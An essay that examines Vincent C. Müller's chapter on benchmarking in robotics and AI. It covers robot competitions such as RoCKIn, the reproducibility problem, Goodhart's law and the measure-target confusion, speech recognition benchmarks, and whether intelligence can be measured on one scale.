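# Vincent C. Müller on measuring progress in AI and robotics: benchmarks and the measure-target confusion

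## What is a benchmark, and why did roboticists want more of them?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard task that researchers run under controlled conditions and score in a fixed way, so that others can repeat the result and compare their own systems with it. Vincent C. Müller, a German philosopher of AI now a professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, argues in a short chapter, *Measuring Progress in Robotics* (2020), that robotics has too few benchmarks, but also that a field can come to care about them too much.

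Müller's chapter appeared in an unlikely place, a book edited by four people who had spent years urging roboticists to benchmark more. The book is *Metrics of Sensory Motor Coordination and Integration in Robots and Animals* (2019), and its editors are Fabio Bonsignorio, Elena Messina, Angel del Pobil and John Hallam. Müller presented a first version of the chapter in Hamburg in 2015 at IROS, a large international conference on intelligent robots. Bonsignorio, Messina and del Pobil ran a day-long open forum at the same conference on replicating experiments and benchmarking robots, according to IROS's *Workshops and Tutorials Proceedings* (2015). The text that Müller (2019) placed in an open archive is dated 26 May 2018. Springer released the e-book in March 2019 but printed 2020 in the copyright line, so citations give either year.

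Müller distinguishes between a target and a measure. The target is what a field wants, for instance robots that work in many settings. The measure is the quantity researchers record as a sign of progress towards it, such as a benchmark score. He worries that people start working to improve the measure and lose sight of the target, but he begins with what a benchmark is.

Müller traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying. Surveyors cut a mark at a known altitude into a building or a rock, fixed an angle iron to it as a "bench", and measured other heights from there. They could also measure back to the mark to catch their errors. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) gives a different origin, in which gunsmiths' testers clamped a rifle to a bench and looked at the spread of several identical shots. Whichever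 is right, both stories involve something fixed and a procedure that anyone can follow.

Müller therefore considers a benchmark a kind of scientific experiment, since other people can replicate what someone has controlled and standardised. He accepts that roboticists also use the word for tests whose conditions nobody can reproduce exactly, because control is a matter of degree. He also doesn't expect a complex robot to perform identically each time, just as a runner doesn't cover the same distance in every Cooper test (how far a person can run in 12 minutes). A single result may therefore be misleading, even when the test is unchanged.

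### Football, javelin and Granny Annie

Robotics has many competitions, which Müller defines as events where people compare whole systems at one place and around the same time. They are good for public relations as well as for science. He sorts them by what a robot competes against. Some are like football, where a team plays against another team, and others are like javelin, where each athlete throws for distance. Javelin throwers can compete without meeting, so their sport has a world record, unlike football.

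A robot competition can therefore be a benchmark only if, as in the javelin, no opponent can interfere with a competitor's performance, because nobody controls what an opponent does. The organisers must also fix the conditions tightly enough for someone else to repeat the test at another time or place. Otherwise they only get a ranking of who did better that day.

Contests with or without an opponent can differ in how tightly organisers fix the conditions. RoboCup, held annually since 1997, is best known for robot football, whose leagues have detailed rulebooks. Müller considers the game so narrow that we can infer very little from a good result about how the same robots would perform under different lighting or on a different surface. In RoboCup Rescue, a contest for search-and-rescue robots, the organisers deliberately change the conditions each time.

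Football and RoboCup Rescue are both slightly less clear-cut examples than Müller suggests. He writes that strict rules at least let people compare performance between one football competition and another, but this is hard to reconcile with his point about the javelin. The rules standardise the pitch but not the opponent, and a 3–0 win over a weak team is a smaller achievement than a 3–0 win over a strong one. RoboCup Rescue includes a good deal of standard testing. Bonsignorio, Messina and del Pobil (2014), in *Fostering Progress in Performance Evaluation and Benchmarking of Robotic and Automation Systems*, report that the event relies on quantifiable measures from existing and draft test methods for disaster robots. Organisers seem able to vary the course as a whole while keeping individual tests standard.

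The most thorough attempt to turn a competition into a benchmark was RoCKIn, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2015. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) describes the two settings the organisers built, a medium-sized factory and the apartment of an ageing woman called Granny Annie. They published the layouts, wall materials and objects, including furniture and plants, so that another group could rebuild the rooms. Teams could bring any robot that met limits on size, weight and safety.

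Robots then faced two sorts of test. One sort, task benchmarks, tested the whole robot. In one task, the robot had to come when Granny Annie called, understand her commands, operate the devices she asked for, find the right objects and bring them to her. The organisers ranked robots first by how many of these steps they completed, then by fewest penalties (for bumping into furniture, say), and then by time. They disqualified any robot that hit Granny Annie. A robot that managed four of the five steps and dropped two objects would beat one that managed three without a fault.

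Functionality benchmarks tested one ability on its own, such as recognising objects or understanding speech. The speech results show why the organisers wanted both kinds of benchmark. In the first run, the best team, from the University of Extremadura, correctly classified 76% of the actions in the commands ("go", "put") but only 28% of the arguments, meaning the objects and places. Watching a robot fail an errand in the apartment would not have been enough to tell that the software often recognised the action but missed the object or place.

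Müller regards the RoCKIn competitions as specified well enough to serve as benchmarks. Amigoni and colleagues, who helped to build them, are more cautious. They distinguish reproducibility, which means that another group can set up the same experiment and get the same result, from repeatability, which means that the result holds up over a number of trials. They reported some progress on reproducibility. At the first competition, in Toulouse in November 2014, they collected complete data for 52 of 76 runs, and the share rose from 43% on the first day to 91% on the last. They thought the results on repeatability were too preliminary for any conclusion. Teams had three or five attempts at each task, and only the best one counted for the ranking, which is fair in a competition but a poor measure of a robot's reliability.

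### Why robots are hard to measure

Müller gives three reasons why measurement is especially awkward in robotics. Roboticists aim to make things, so they can often support a theory only by building a machine and trying it out, rather than by deriving a prediction and measuring it. The parts of a robot also interact with one another and with the surroundings, and these interactions are difficult to isolate. Finally, laboratories often use unique hardware and software, which makes it hard for others to reproduce a result or work out which component was responsible for it.

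In RoboCup@Home, a RoboCup contest for household robots, a robot's performance on one task could affect its score on another. Teams scored low on navigation, and Amigoni and colleagues quote the explanation that robots could earn some of the navigation points only after completing another task, however well they navigated. The RoCKIn organisers avoided this problem by putting robots in position before the object-recognition test began. The fix is sensible, but it cannot show how well the separate abilities will work together.

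In *Robotic Research* (2015), Gianluca Antonelli, a specialist in robot control, recalls papers that presented a control method with a simulated two-link arm. The model needed no more than 20 numbers, and any reader could rerun the simulation in half a day. Robots now have many more joints and sensors. Antonelli finds that perception research has coped, because laboratories can share recorded sensor data and run different algorithms on it. Control research is much harder to reproduce, because a control program depends on a particular robot, and laboratories that release their code very rarely supply the robot as well.

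Müller expects common hardware and software platforms to help with the problem of unique machines, so it may be the most temporary of the difficulties he raises. He grants that other fields have the same problem. A civil engineer, for example, cannot build a railway bridge several times to see what happens to it, and has to rely on models and component tests.

### The case for benchmarks

Roboticists who wanted more benchmarks had organised well before Müller wrote. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, had a special interest group on good experimental methodology and benchmarking. Bonsignorio coordinated it, with Hallam and del Pobil as co-chairs. Müller says the group began in 2006, but Bonsignorio gives the year as 2008 in *Replicable and measureable robotics research* (Robohub, 2016). The IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, approved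 a technical committee on the same subject in 2009. By Müller's count, the two groups had held at least 31 workshops at leading robotics conferences.

*The Role of Experiments in Robotics Research*, a 2010 workshop paper by Bonsignorio, Hallam and colleagues, argues that researchers should build on what other groups have found instead of starting from scratch. To do that, they need to be able to replicate results and compare them with rival results by agreed criteria. Robotics papers often allow neither. The paper estimates that more than 90% of them include some test in simulation or in the field, but many of these tests serve to persuade readers without giving them the means to check the results. Bonsignorio was blunter on Robohub, where he complained of "proof by video" and of the attitude that "it worked once in my lab".

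Antonelli reports a typical conversation from a conference coffee break. A researcher had asked a PhD student to implement a published method, but it never worked. They lost six months and did not know why it had failed. The supervisor ends up trusting neither the student nor the algorithm. Since people seldom publish such failures, the next group may well repeat them.

The lack of benchmarks also caused commercial problems. Bonsignorio and colleagues observed in 2014 that buyers could compare cars by top speed and computers by memory, but no one had a shared method for comparing how intelligently or robustly robots behave in a kitchen or a hospital room. Investors had no objective way to tell whether a prototype improved on the state of the art, so they took on more risk than they needed to, and inventions moved more slowly from the laboratory into industry.

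Strictly speaking, much of this supports replicable experiments, not benchmarks. A laboratory could document its experiment perfectly and still use a task that nobody else uses. Researchers need benchmarks to compare methods. To learn whether one method beats another, they have to try both on the same task and score them the same way. Replication is a precondition for this, as the 2014 article also states.

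Many roboticists objected that their field is too diverse for benchmarks, since a walking machine and a mapping algorithm have little in common to compare. Bonsignorio, Hallam and colleagues reply that biology studies things at least as varied and complex. Mendel's laws hold only for species that reproduce sexually, yet few people deny that biology is a science. Roboticists can likewise state in advance which systems, tasks and environments their claims cover, for example only wheeled robots that make maps with laser scanners.

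The paper lists what this would require in visual servoing, which uses feedback from a camera to steer a robot. Researchers would report the lighting, the background, the camera's model and frame rate, the computer, and the software libraries. They would say how they measured the positioning error and the time the robot took to settle. They would vary the visual features, document how they did so, and publish the conditions under which the method failed.

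This is a good answer to the charge that comparison is impossible, but researchers can make a result comparable only by tying it to a particular context. Müller starts from the same observation and draws a less encouraging conclusion, because roboticists want machines for a broad variety of contexts.

Antonelli supports the push for benchmarks, with reservations. He calls replicability the main road to the scientific method, but warns that competitions may tempt teams to meet deadlines with quick and dirty fixes and neglect longer-term research.

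The campaign had some effect. The IEEE's robotics magazine devoted its September 2015 issue to replicable research, and IEEE RAS's *Reproducible Articles (R-Articles), Short Replication Articles (r-articles), Reply Articles* now gives guidelines for submitting such work. The demand also spread beyond the original groups. VentureBeat's *As robotic grasping improves, rivals debate the metrics of success* (2020) reports that 19 people from universities, companies and standards bodies called in 2018 for an open discussion of how to measure progress in robotic grasping. They included leaders at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and at Nvidia.

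### From benchmark to safety certificate

Müller treats benchmarks as a way to track progress. They can also help decide whether a machine is safe enough to sell or operate, a use he does not discuss. Alan Winfield, a roboticist whom Müller thanks for comments on his chapter, makes this case with Matthew Studley. They describe benchmarks as informal standards, which a research community develops without the drafting and approval procedures of a national or international standards body. Certification is a further step, in which an independent body gives written assurance that a product meets specific requirements.

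Standards are voluntary, but regulators rely on them when they need to assess a product. British electricians follow the wiring standard BS 7671 because it is the most widely accepted way to show that they comply with the law. The international standard ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for robots that care for people, and a companion document from 2020 gives the test methods.

Some tests have moved from competitions towards standards in this way. Bonsignorio and colleagues mention a robot perception contest that tested how accurately a system could determine an object's position and orientation. That test became the technical basis for a draft standard at ASTM, a standards organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds its test courses for mobile robots out of wood, which makes them cheap to copy.

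Benchmarks can be justified by their use in certification, even if they do not track scientific progress. To approve a care robot, an inspector needs the same test for every manufacturer and a clear line between pass and fail, but does not need to know whether robotics as a whole is advancing. A narrow, tightly specified test suits that purpose well, provided it covers the conditions in which the robot could hurt someone.

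However, the arrangement protects people only where a regulator has authority. Winfield and Studley note that in Britain a care robot in a hospital or care home arguably comes under the workplace safety regulator, but no regulator covers the same robot in a private home.

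## What is the measure-target confusion, and does the argument hold?

Müller's argument that a field can care too much about its benchmarks has roughly four steps:

1. A benchmark needs fixed conditions, so a result on it holds only under those conditions.
2. Roboticists want whole systems that work in a broad variety of conditions.
3. Once funders and reviewers reward a score, researchers work to raise it.
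4. A field that aims at benchmark scores may therefore raise them without getting the robots it wanted.

Müller illustrates the first step by comparing an industrial robot with an autonomous car. A robot that sets a certain number of welding points per minute in one factory will do the same in the next, because the manufacturer can specify and reproduce the conditions. But he writes that an autonomous car's speed on a closed racing track is no evidence of how it would do with traffic on the track.

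"Nothing" is too strong, because a car that cannot stay on an empty track is unlikely to manage in traffic. Müller also writes later that if a measure is good, progress on it implies at least some progress towards the target. He needs only the weaker claim that a good score does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. The first step also does not make benchmarks narrow. Organisers have to fix the conditions, but they could include a hundred different rooms, and the result would still be a benchmark, though an expensive one.

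The argument depends mostly on its third step. Without it, a narrow benchmark is just incomplete evidence, harmless to anyone who treats it that way.

In the abstract that Springer published, Müller argues that a focus on benchmarking "will be a hindrance for progress", but in the archived text of May 2018 he argues only that it "can be" one. Although the archived text came out before the printed date, it is probably the later version, because it gives a 2017 publication date for an article that Springer's reference list still has as forthcoming. Apart from "will be", all quotations from Müller here follow the archived text. One good example would establish that such a focus can hinder progress, but the claim that it will is a prediction about how fields usually behave and needs much more evidence.

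### A robot in a hundred kitchens

An invented example illustrates what "hindrance" might mean. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time in each of 100 kitchens, ten of which form the benchmark. Its makers could improve it generally, adding 10 percentage points in every kitchen, or tune it to the benchmark, adding 40 points in those ten kitchens and nothing in the others. Tuning might even lower the success rate by 5 points in each of the other 90, for example because the software now relies on a cupboard layout that only the benchmark kitchens have.

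| | Benchmark score (10 kitchens) | True average (100 kitchens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 50% | 50% |
| General work | 60% | 60% |
| Tuning, no effect elsewhere | 90% | 54% |
| Tuning, 5 points lost elsewhere | 90% | 49.5% |

The true average after tuning is (10 × 90 + 90 × 50) / 100 = 54, or (10 × 90 + 90 × 45) / 100 = 49.5 if performance in the other kitchens drops to 45%. At 54, the robot has improved, but less than half as much as it would have from general work. Tuning sets the field back only if it lowers performance in each of the other kitchens by more than about 4.4 points. Müller's "hindrance" could mean either slower progress or a real decline, and nobody could tell them apart from the benchmark score, since it is 90% in both cases.

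Tuning is the right choice for a customer who will only use the robot in those ten kitchens. For that customer, the benchmark is the target, much as it is for Müller's welding robot.

The size of the benchmark matters too. Suppose the makers can gain a total of 400 points by tuning, spread evenly over the benchmark kitchens. With ten kitchens, they gain 40 points in each. With 50 kitchens, they gain 8 in each, so general work, which gains 10, produces the better score as well. The two strategies tie at 40 kitchens. Real tuning won't divide up so neatly, but the example counts against Müller's remark that better measures "will never be a solution to the measure-target confusion", because a broader benchmark can make tuning raise the score less than general work does, even though a gap between measure and target remains.

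### The funder and the speech researcher

Müller's direct evidence is two conversations, which he describes as anecdotal. In 2011 he suggested to a senior person in robotics funding that funding agencies, too, had an interest in measuring progress. The funder replied, "We have benchmarks and demos coming out of our ears", but knew that systems that worked well at project reviews might not do much afterwards.

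Müller takes the funder's remark as a call for high-quality benchmarks, which seems right. But on that reading, it only weakly supports his thesis. The funder was complaining about tests that proved too little, and a field can have that problem without anyone caring too much about a good test. The remark also seems to conflict with Müller's view that robotics has too few benchmarks, unless the funder was using the word "benchmark" loosely.

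The conversation from 2012 is more relevant. Müller asked a senior speech recognition researcher what advantage that field had over research on cognitive systems, meaning systems that learn from their own experience and use what they learned flexibly. The researcher named the benchmarks that everybody knew and used, and said they had been extremely useful but had also stifled progress, because people designed their systems and papers "to the test" and ignored whatever it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions.

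Speech recognition is a good place to check this claim, because its researchers have shared tests since the 1980s. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, wrote a letter comparing people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Hermansky and Morgan (2003) recall in *Show What You Know* that the letter did the field great harm. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, later got round such doubts. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology curate shared sets of recordings, and he graded his programme by how well systems recognised them. One early set, TIMIT, held about five hours of speech, with 630 people speaking ten sentences each. Funders could see progress from year to year, and researchers could improve their systems by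 making small changes and keeping the ones that helped. Many people credit Wayne with starting a revolution in speech recognition.

The sponsors also kept changing the test. According to *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013), researchers in the early 1990s started with an artificial task with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and by the middle of the decade their systems could take unrestricted dictation with reasonable accuracy. DARPA and the National Security Agency set increasingly hard tasks, up to news broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls. For years, researchers aimed at benchmarks and got closer to what they wanted, in part because the sponsors kept moving the benchmarks towards ordinary speech.

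The complaint that Müller heard was also an old one. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that the habit of always cutting the word error rate often suppresses innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading methods for years, so almost any really new method would do worse at first. He gave examples of work that had improved speech recognition by way of higher error rates, in one case 130%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the system wrongly inserts.)

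Hermansky and Morgan compared the situation to a landscape with several valleys, where height stands for error. Someone who only walks downhill will reach the bottom of the nearest valley and stay there, even if the next one is deeper. They wanted journals to judge an experiment by the importance of its question and the skill of the work, whether or not the error rate fell. They suspected that much of the censorship was self-imposed, because as reviewers and editors they had rarely seen a paper that reported only a negative result.

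In interviews reported in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), some older researchers in language technology describe a similar loss. They remember the "patient money" that DARPA once gave out without asking for deliverables. One recalled that the agency used to fund crazy ideas that might be breakthroughs, but that under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, the attitude became "show me the metrics". These researchers built their careers under the old system and may remember it too favorably.

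Yet *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's shared tests with helping AI make a large change of approach, from symbolic methods, which rely on explicit rules, to machine learning. Perhaps a shared test favours a new method that scores well straight away and holds back one that needs several years to catch up, in which case both Wayne's admirers and Bourlard could be right.

*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) reports that speech recognition systems had passed human accuracy on the two most studied benchmarks several years earlier, although people still understood speech better in most settings. Further gains on those benchmarks no longer corresponded to gains in practical value.

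Both halves of the researcher's 2012 remark hold up. Nobody can say whether speech recognition would have done better without its benchmarks, because there is no history without them to compare. The record is decent evidence that a focus on benchmarking "can be a hindrance", but very little evidence that it "will be" one.

### From the h-index to Kant

Müller's clearest example is how universities compare scientists when they hire and promote. They count publications, grants and citations, and they use the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Müller thinks such numbers are presumably better than intuition alone. The harm begins when a researcher tries to raise their h-index instead of doing better science. Project milestones carry the same risk, because a team can meet them without caring much whether the project is going well.

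These examples fit his thesis well because in each, someone uses a measure to hand out rewards and other people adjust their work to it. Müller gives no figures on how often this happens and relies on academic readers to recognise it.

He also compares robotics with three disciplines that he thinks were harmed by attempts to make them scientific. In the 1787 preface to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant complained that metaphysics was still "merely random groping" and had not found "the secure path of a science". Kant proposed a method modelled on experiment in the natural sciences, and Müller thinks this project misdirected philosophy for at least a century. Behaviourist psychologists accepted only observable data, a restriction that psychologists took decades to overcome. The historian Leopold von Ranke wanted historians to say only what actually happened, which Müller calls an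 impossible aim.

Müller sees in all three a confusion between a target and a quantifiable measure of progress towards it. This confusion is hard to find in Kant, who had no quantity that metaphysicians could try to increase. Ranke had none either. He held historians to a standard of accuracy, and if nobody can meet that standard, it is a bad target rather than a measure mistaken for one. Behaviourism comes closest, because behaviourists did measure things. But many held that behaviour was the proper subject of psychology, so they had openly changed the target.

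The three cases are better examples of scholars narrowing a field to what a favoured method could handle, which can happen without anyone chasing a score. Müller quotes Kant's own remark that logic owes its success entirely to its limitations. Roboticists could make the same mistake if they dropped all problems that don't suit standard tests, and the speech researcher's point about gestures is a small example of this.

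Müller also chose cases that, by his account, went badly. Mathematics and physics, which Kant admired for having found the secure path, are poor evidence that following it fails. At best, the comparison shows that imitating successful sciences has risks for roboticists.

### A mistake in thought or an effect of incentives?

Müller uses the term "measure-target confusion" for two different things. He introduces it, after the passage on Ranke, as the mistake of thinking that reaching the measure means reaching the target. A page later he applies it to what happens when a measure becomes a social target and people change their behaviour to suit it. This second effect comes from incentives and can occur without anyone being confused.

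Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, retell a Soviet cartoon in which planners set a nail factory's target in tons, so the factory makes one gigantic nail. The factory's workers presumably know that the country doesn't need it. The people Müller cites didn't confuse the measure with the target either. The funder knew that demonstrations proved little, and the speech researcher could say exactly what the benchmarks left out.

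In the invented example, a laboratory could know every figure in the table and still choose tuning, because its next grant depends on the benchmark score. Müller's closing advice is to set targets, use benchmarks, and always remember that "benchmarks are measures, not targets". This is good advice for someone who confuses the two, but the laboratory already knows the difference.

In Müller's defence, roboticists review one another's papers and grant applications, and so set many of the incentives themselves. If reviewers kept the target in mind, they might stop rewarding scores for their own sake. But they would also have to act on it, and the funder of 2011 was still overwhelmed with demos despite already having the target in mind. Müller's fuller proposal, which adds real-life testing and expert judgement, could do more because it would change what reviewers look at.

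Incentives can also produce the mistake. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) had experienced chess players bet on unfinished games, an experiment that SF Magazine's *let me explain!* describes in detail. The players saw each board along with its material count, a simple measure that ignores where the pieces stand. One side was winning some games because it had more pieces and others because its pieces were better placed. A chess engine rated both kinds of game about equally lopsided, so a player who bet more on the games with extra pieces was relying on the imperfect measure.

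The players bet first for themselves, then for a boss, and then for themselves again. The boss split a bonus among four players at a time and saw the material count but not the board. Players who could not explain their bets to the boss relied more on the material count. They kept favouring it when they bet for themselves again, even though they had no one to impress. Both effects were weaker among players who could explain their bets.

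Accounting researchers call the change in behaviour "operational distortion" and the lasting belief in the measure "surrogation". This was one laboratory game, and a research field might behave differently over ten years. But the experienced players surely knew that position matters in chess, and the incentive seems to have made them less aware of it. This partly excuses Müller's use of one name for the two problems, since each makes the other worse. It also suggests that people may become less aware of the target when they have the most reason to pursue a high score.

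### Campbell, Goodhart and four ways to fail

Müller takes the incentive effect from Donald Campbell, an American social scientist. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Müller then offers a "more intuitive formulation" without citing a source: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Hood and Piotrowska treat it as a restatement of Goodhart's law, which Müller does not name. Strathern was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), so Müller's passage on the h-index is close to her original subject.

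The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower point in the 1970s, that a statistical regularity will tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, explains that Goodhart had British monetary policy in mind. The money supply had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until policymakers tried to control them by targeting the money supply.

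Davies objects to the popular version of Goodhart's law because some measures remain good when they become targets. A thermostat measures temperature and also has a target temperature, and the number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Goodhart's problem arises when people target something that is only correlated with what they want. Davies accepts that people can game other measures too (officials could hide smallpox cases, for instance), but he regards that as a more general problem. On his view, "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for failing to test for the outcome one wants. A roboticist who agreed would put more effort into improving benchmarks than into warning about them.

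Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail to reflect a goal once someone optimises for the measure. The robot examples here are invented.

- **Regressional.** A score is partly ability and partly luck, so picking the top scorer also picks luck. If the two are independent and vary equally (and follow a normal distribution), a robot that scores 20 points above average will on average be only 10 points better in ability.
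- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the normal range fails at the extremes. Among slow household robots the faster ones may be more useful, but a very fast one spills the tea.
- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. If the organisers brighten the lights in the test room, every robot may recognise more objects, and no robot has improved.
- **Adversarial.** The people under evaluation have goals of their own. A laboratory wants its grant renewed, so it tunes its robot to the ten benchmark kitchens.

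Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under the adversarial kind, and most of Müller's worry belongs there too. His remedy works better against some of the other kinds. An organiser who remembers the goal will leave the lights alone, and a funder who remembers that scores include luck can ask for more trials. But selecting on a noisy score will still favour lucky robots, even when everyone thinks clearly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) treats bringing a metric closer to the goal and stopping people from gaming the remaining difference as separate tasks. Müller's single term makes it easy to overlook the second.

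### Reception

Müller's chapter seems to have drawn little response. Web searches return catalogue records but no published reply or work that cites it, though a full citation index might list some. The chapter is unrelated to *The Tyranny of Metrics*, a better-known book on a similar theme by the American historian Jerry Z. Muller.

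## How does Müller think progress should be measured?

Müller advises roboticists to keep using benchmarks, but to choose them only after stating an overall target and then specific targets for whole systems and for components. A group that builds household robots might have the overall target of making a robot that can help in any home. Its specific targets could include fetching a named object, which is a target for the whole robot, and recognising cups, which is a target for one component.

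Müller adds in his abstract that benchmarks alone will not be enough, and asks for "sophisticated benchmarks, plus real-life testing, plus qualitative judgment". All three are useful because each can reveal something the others miss. Benchmarks let laboratories compare systems, but only under conditions fixed in advance. A robot in a real home meets conditions that nobody planned, but another laboratory cannot repeat the trial. An experienced roboticist may recognise that a method deserves more work even though it has done badly in both kinds of test.

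Müller says very little about how to do real-life testing or use judgment, the parts of measurement that are not benchmarks. His only remark on real-life testing is that current competitions are not "real life" scenarios. On judgment, he cites the Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 statement on research metrics whose first principle is that numbers should support expert assessment. He agrees with it, but asks "who will listen to the experts" once a single number sums up a researcher's performance, and he offers no answer. Experts could be ignored in the same way once a robot has a benchmark score.

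Müller also leaves open who should judge progress. Other roboticists know the most, but they compete for the same grants and may share the same habits. Users know whether a robot helps them, but not whether its software is an advance. Müller can't simply let the experts overrule the measurements either, because he does not trust intuition alone.

Suppose a robot scores 90% on a benchmark and a panel of experts considers its software the best in years, but the families who try it stop using it within a month. A buyer should listen to the families. A research funder might reasonably side with the experts if the families gave up because of a weak gripper that any manufacturer could replace. Stating the target beforehand, as Müller advises, therefore helps. But a target as broad as "robots that work in many settings" would not settle which evidence matters most, and he gives no rule for weighing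 it. He may think no such rule exists, because he concludes that there is "no way to precisely specify progress or to measure it".

### Thirty measures of progress

Müller had already tried to describe progress in more detail in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller 2012), which sets out what researchers would have to achieve to build better cognitive systems. The paper grew out of three workshops held by EUCog, a European research network, and was meant to present challenges that every school of thought in the field could accept.

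They rejected "grand challenges" such as RoboCup and DARPA's driverless vehicle contests, because a team can win with tricks that suit only the task, without improving anyone's understanding of cognition. They call this "design to the test". They also rejected a list of separate problems to solve one at a time, because they think cognitive abilities depend on one another.

Gomila and Müller's objection to contests depends on what one wants to achieve. DARPA wanted vehicles that could drive themselves, so it would not have considered a trick that made a vehicle drive well a failure. Gomila and Müller say they want theoretical rather than technical progress. In the later chapter, Müller wants robots that work in a broad variety of contexts, so the 2012 measures he recommends there come from a project with a different target.

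Gomila and Müller define a cognitive system as one that learns from experience, uses what it has learned flexibly, and has its own goals. A machine with all its knowledge built in does not qualify, however well it performs, and neither does an animal that has only reflexes. They accept that there will be borderline cases. They derive six headings from this definition and list 30 "measures of progress" under them.

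| Heading | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain world | 1–7 | Moving from virtual to real environments |
| Learning from experience | 8–11 | Finding analogies between different domains |
| Knowledge | 12–15 | Combining information from several senses |
| Flexible use of knowledge | 16–22 | Using rules of thumb to avoid endless calculation |
| Autonomy | 23–25 | Developing new goals |
| Social systems | 26–30 | Going from imitation to cooperation and joint action |

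### Putting a number on measure 1

On measure 1, a system is better if it can deal with more uncertainty and more variation in things like lighting, distance, size and time limits. Gomila and Müller do not attach a scale to this measure, but testers could create one by asking a robot to fetch a cup under different lighting and recording the range over which it succeeds at least 80% of the time. Suppose robot A manages this from 100 to 800 lux (a unit of illumination) and robot B from 50 to 1,600 lux. A's range covers three doublings of the light and B's covers five, so B copes with more variation.

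Now suppose the testers also vary the distance. A can fetch cups from 1 to 8 metres away, which is three doublings, and B only from 1 to 2 metres, which is one. If the testers add the doublings for light and distance, the robots tie at 6. If they multiply them, to estimate how many combinations of light and distance each robot can handle, A wins by 9 to 5. If they weight each condition by how often it occurs in real homes, B could win if most cups are within two metres. The last method is probably closest to what a buyer wants, but it requires data from real homes, so some of Müller's real-life testing would have to come before the benchmark.

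None of these scores measures uncertainty, however. For Gomila and Müller, a world is uncertain if the system has difficulty anticipating what will happen. If B's makers had trained it at every light level from 50 to 1,600 lux, the test would contain plenty of variation but little uncertainty. A better test would put the robot in conditions it had never encountered and count how many attempts it needed to get back to its usual success rate. This would measure learning from experience, which makes a system cognitive by their definition. But testers would have to know what each robot had trained on and use new conditions each time, because laboratories could train on the old ones.

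### Is it a wish-list?

Müller grants that none of the 30 measures is a benchmark, but claims that benchmarks could be specified for all of them. That is plausible for measure 1 but harder to believe for measures such as 7, 18 and 22, which are research directions. Measure 7 is to explore new materials, sensors and actuators. In measure 18, Gomila and Müller recommend a particular theory of how control could arise without a central decision-maker, and in measure 22 they suggest that emotions could help a system assess a situation quickly. A benchmark could test whether a robot assesses situations quickly and well, but a robot without anything like emotions might pass it.

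Gomila and Müller concede part of this. They say that measure 9, which requires a system to store information in a form that can directly guide its behaviour, is hard to view as a scale and looks more like a design requirement. Their introduction promises "well-defined milestones", but when discussing flexibility they say they cannot yet set clear ones. In the conclusion they rule out milestones for cognition as a whole because cognitive beings are too diverse.

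The gap is most awkward for flexibility, because flexibility is central to their definition. They also point out that flexible behaviour may be unpredictable, whereas engineers want robots to be reliable for safety. A benchmark that rewards a robot for doing the same thing every time could therefore penalise the flexibility they want.

Measure 25 is odd for another reason. It counts a move from systems with few parameters to more complex systems as progress, but designers can make a system more complex by adding parameters and letting them interact, without building a better robot. A laboratory that pursued complexity for its own sake would be a good example of the measure-target confusion.

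In his chapter, Müller criticises a 2015 European robotics roadmap on similar grounds. Its technology sections include parts headed "Benchmarks and Metrics", but he finds no benchmarks in them, typically just a "wish-list" of desirable features, only some of them measurable. Much the same criticism applies to his own list of 30 "Measures of progress", since not all of the entries are measures. His list is based on a definition, though, so a reader can ask why an item belongs there. Müller could also reply that the list provides the specific targets and that benchmarks come later. But when he wrote the chapter, about six years after the list, he still said only that people could specify benchmarks.

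### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Robots A and B are a small example of why Müller doubts that one number can measure intelligence. An IQ score reduces human intelligence to a single figure, on a scale that psychologists developed to reflect how children's minds develop. Müller asks whether people have any single property that it measures. He complains that Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, who write about the future of AI, don't say what intelligence is but assume that AI moves along one axis, so that one system could be twice as intelligent as another.

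Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make this case at length, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. To measure intelligence with a single number, someone would have to sort all tasks into kinds, decide how much each kind matters, and combine the results. They imagine a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, and argue that there will always be an equally plausible model that gives a very different figure. IQ tests do not solve the problem. Language models can already score above the human average on them, but skill at such puzzles need not indicate wider abilities in a machine, even if it does in people.

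They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. If so, a bizarre mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. Nor do brilliant results on one kind of task prove that the system can do much else.

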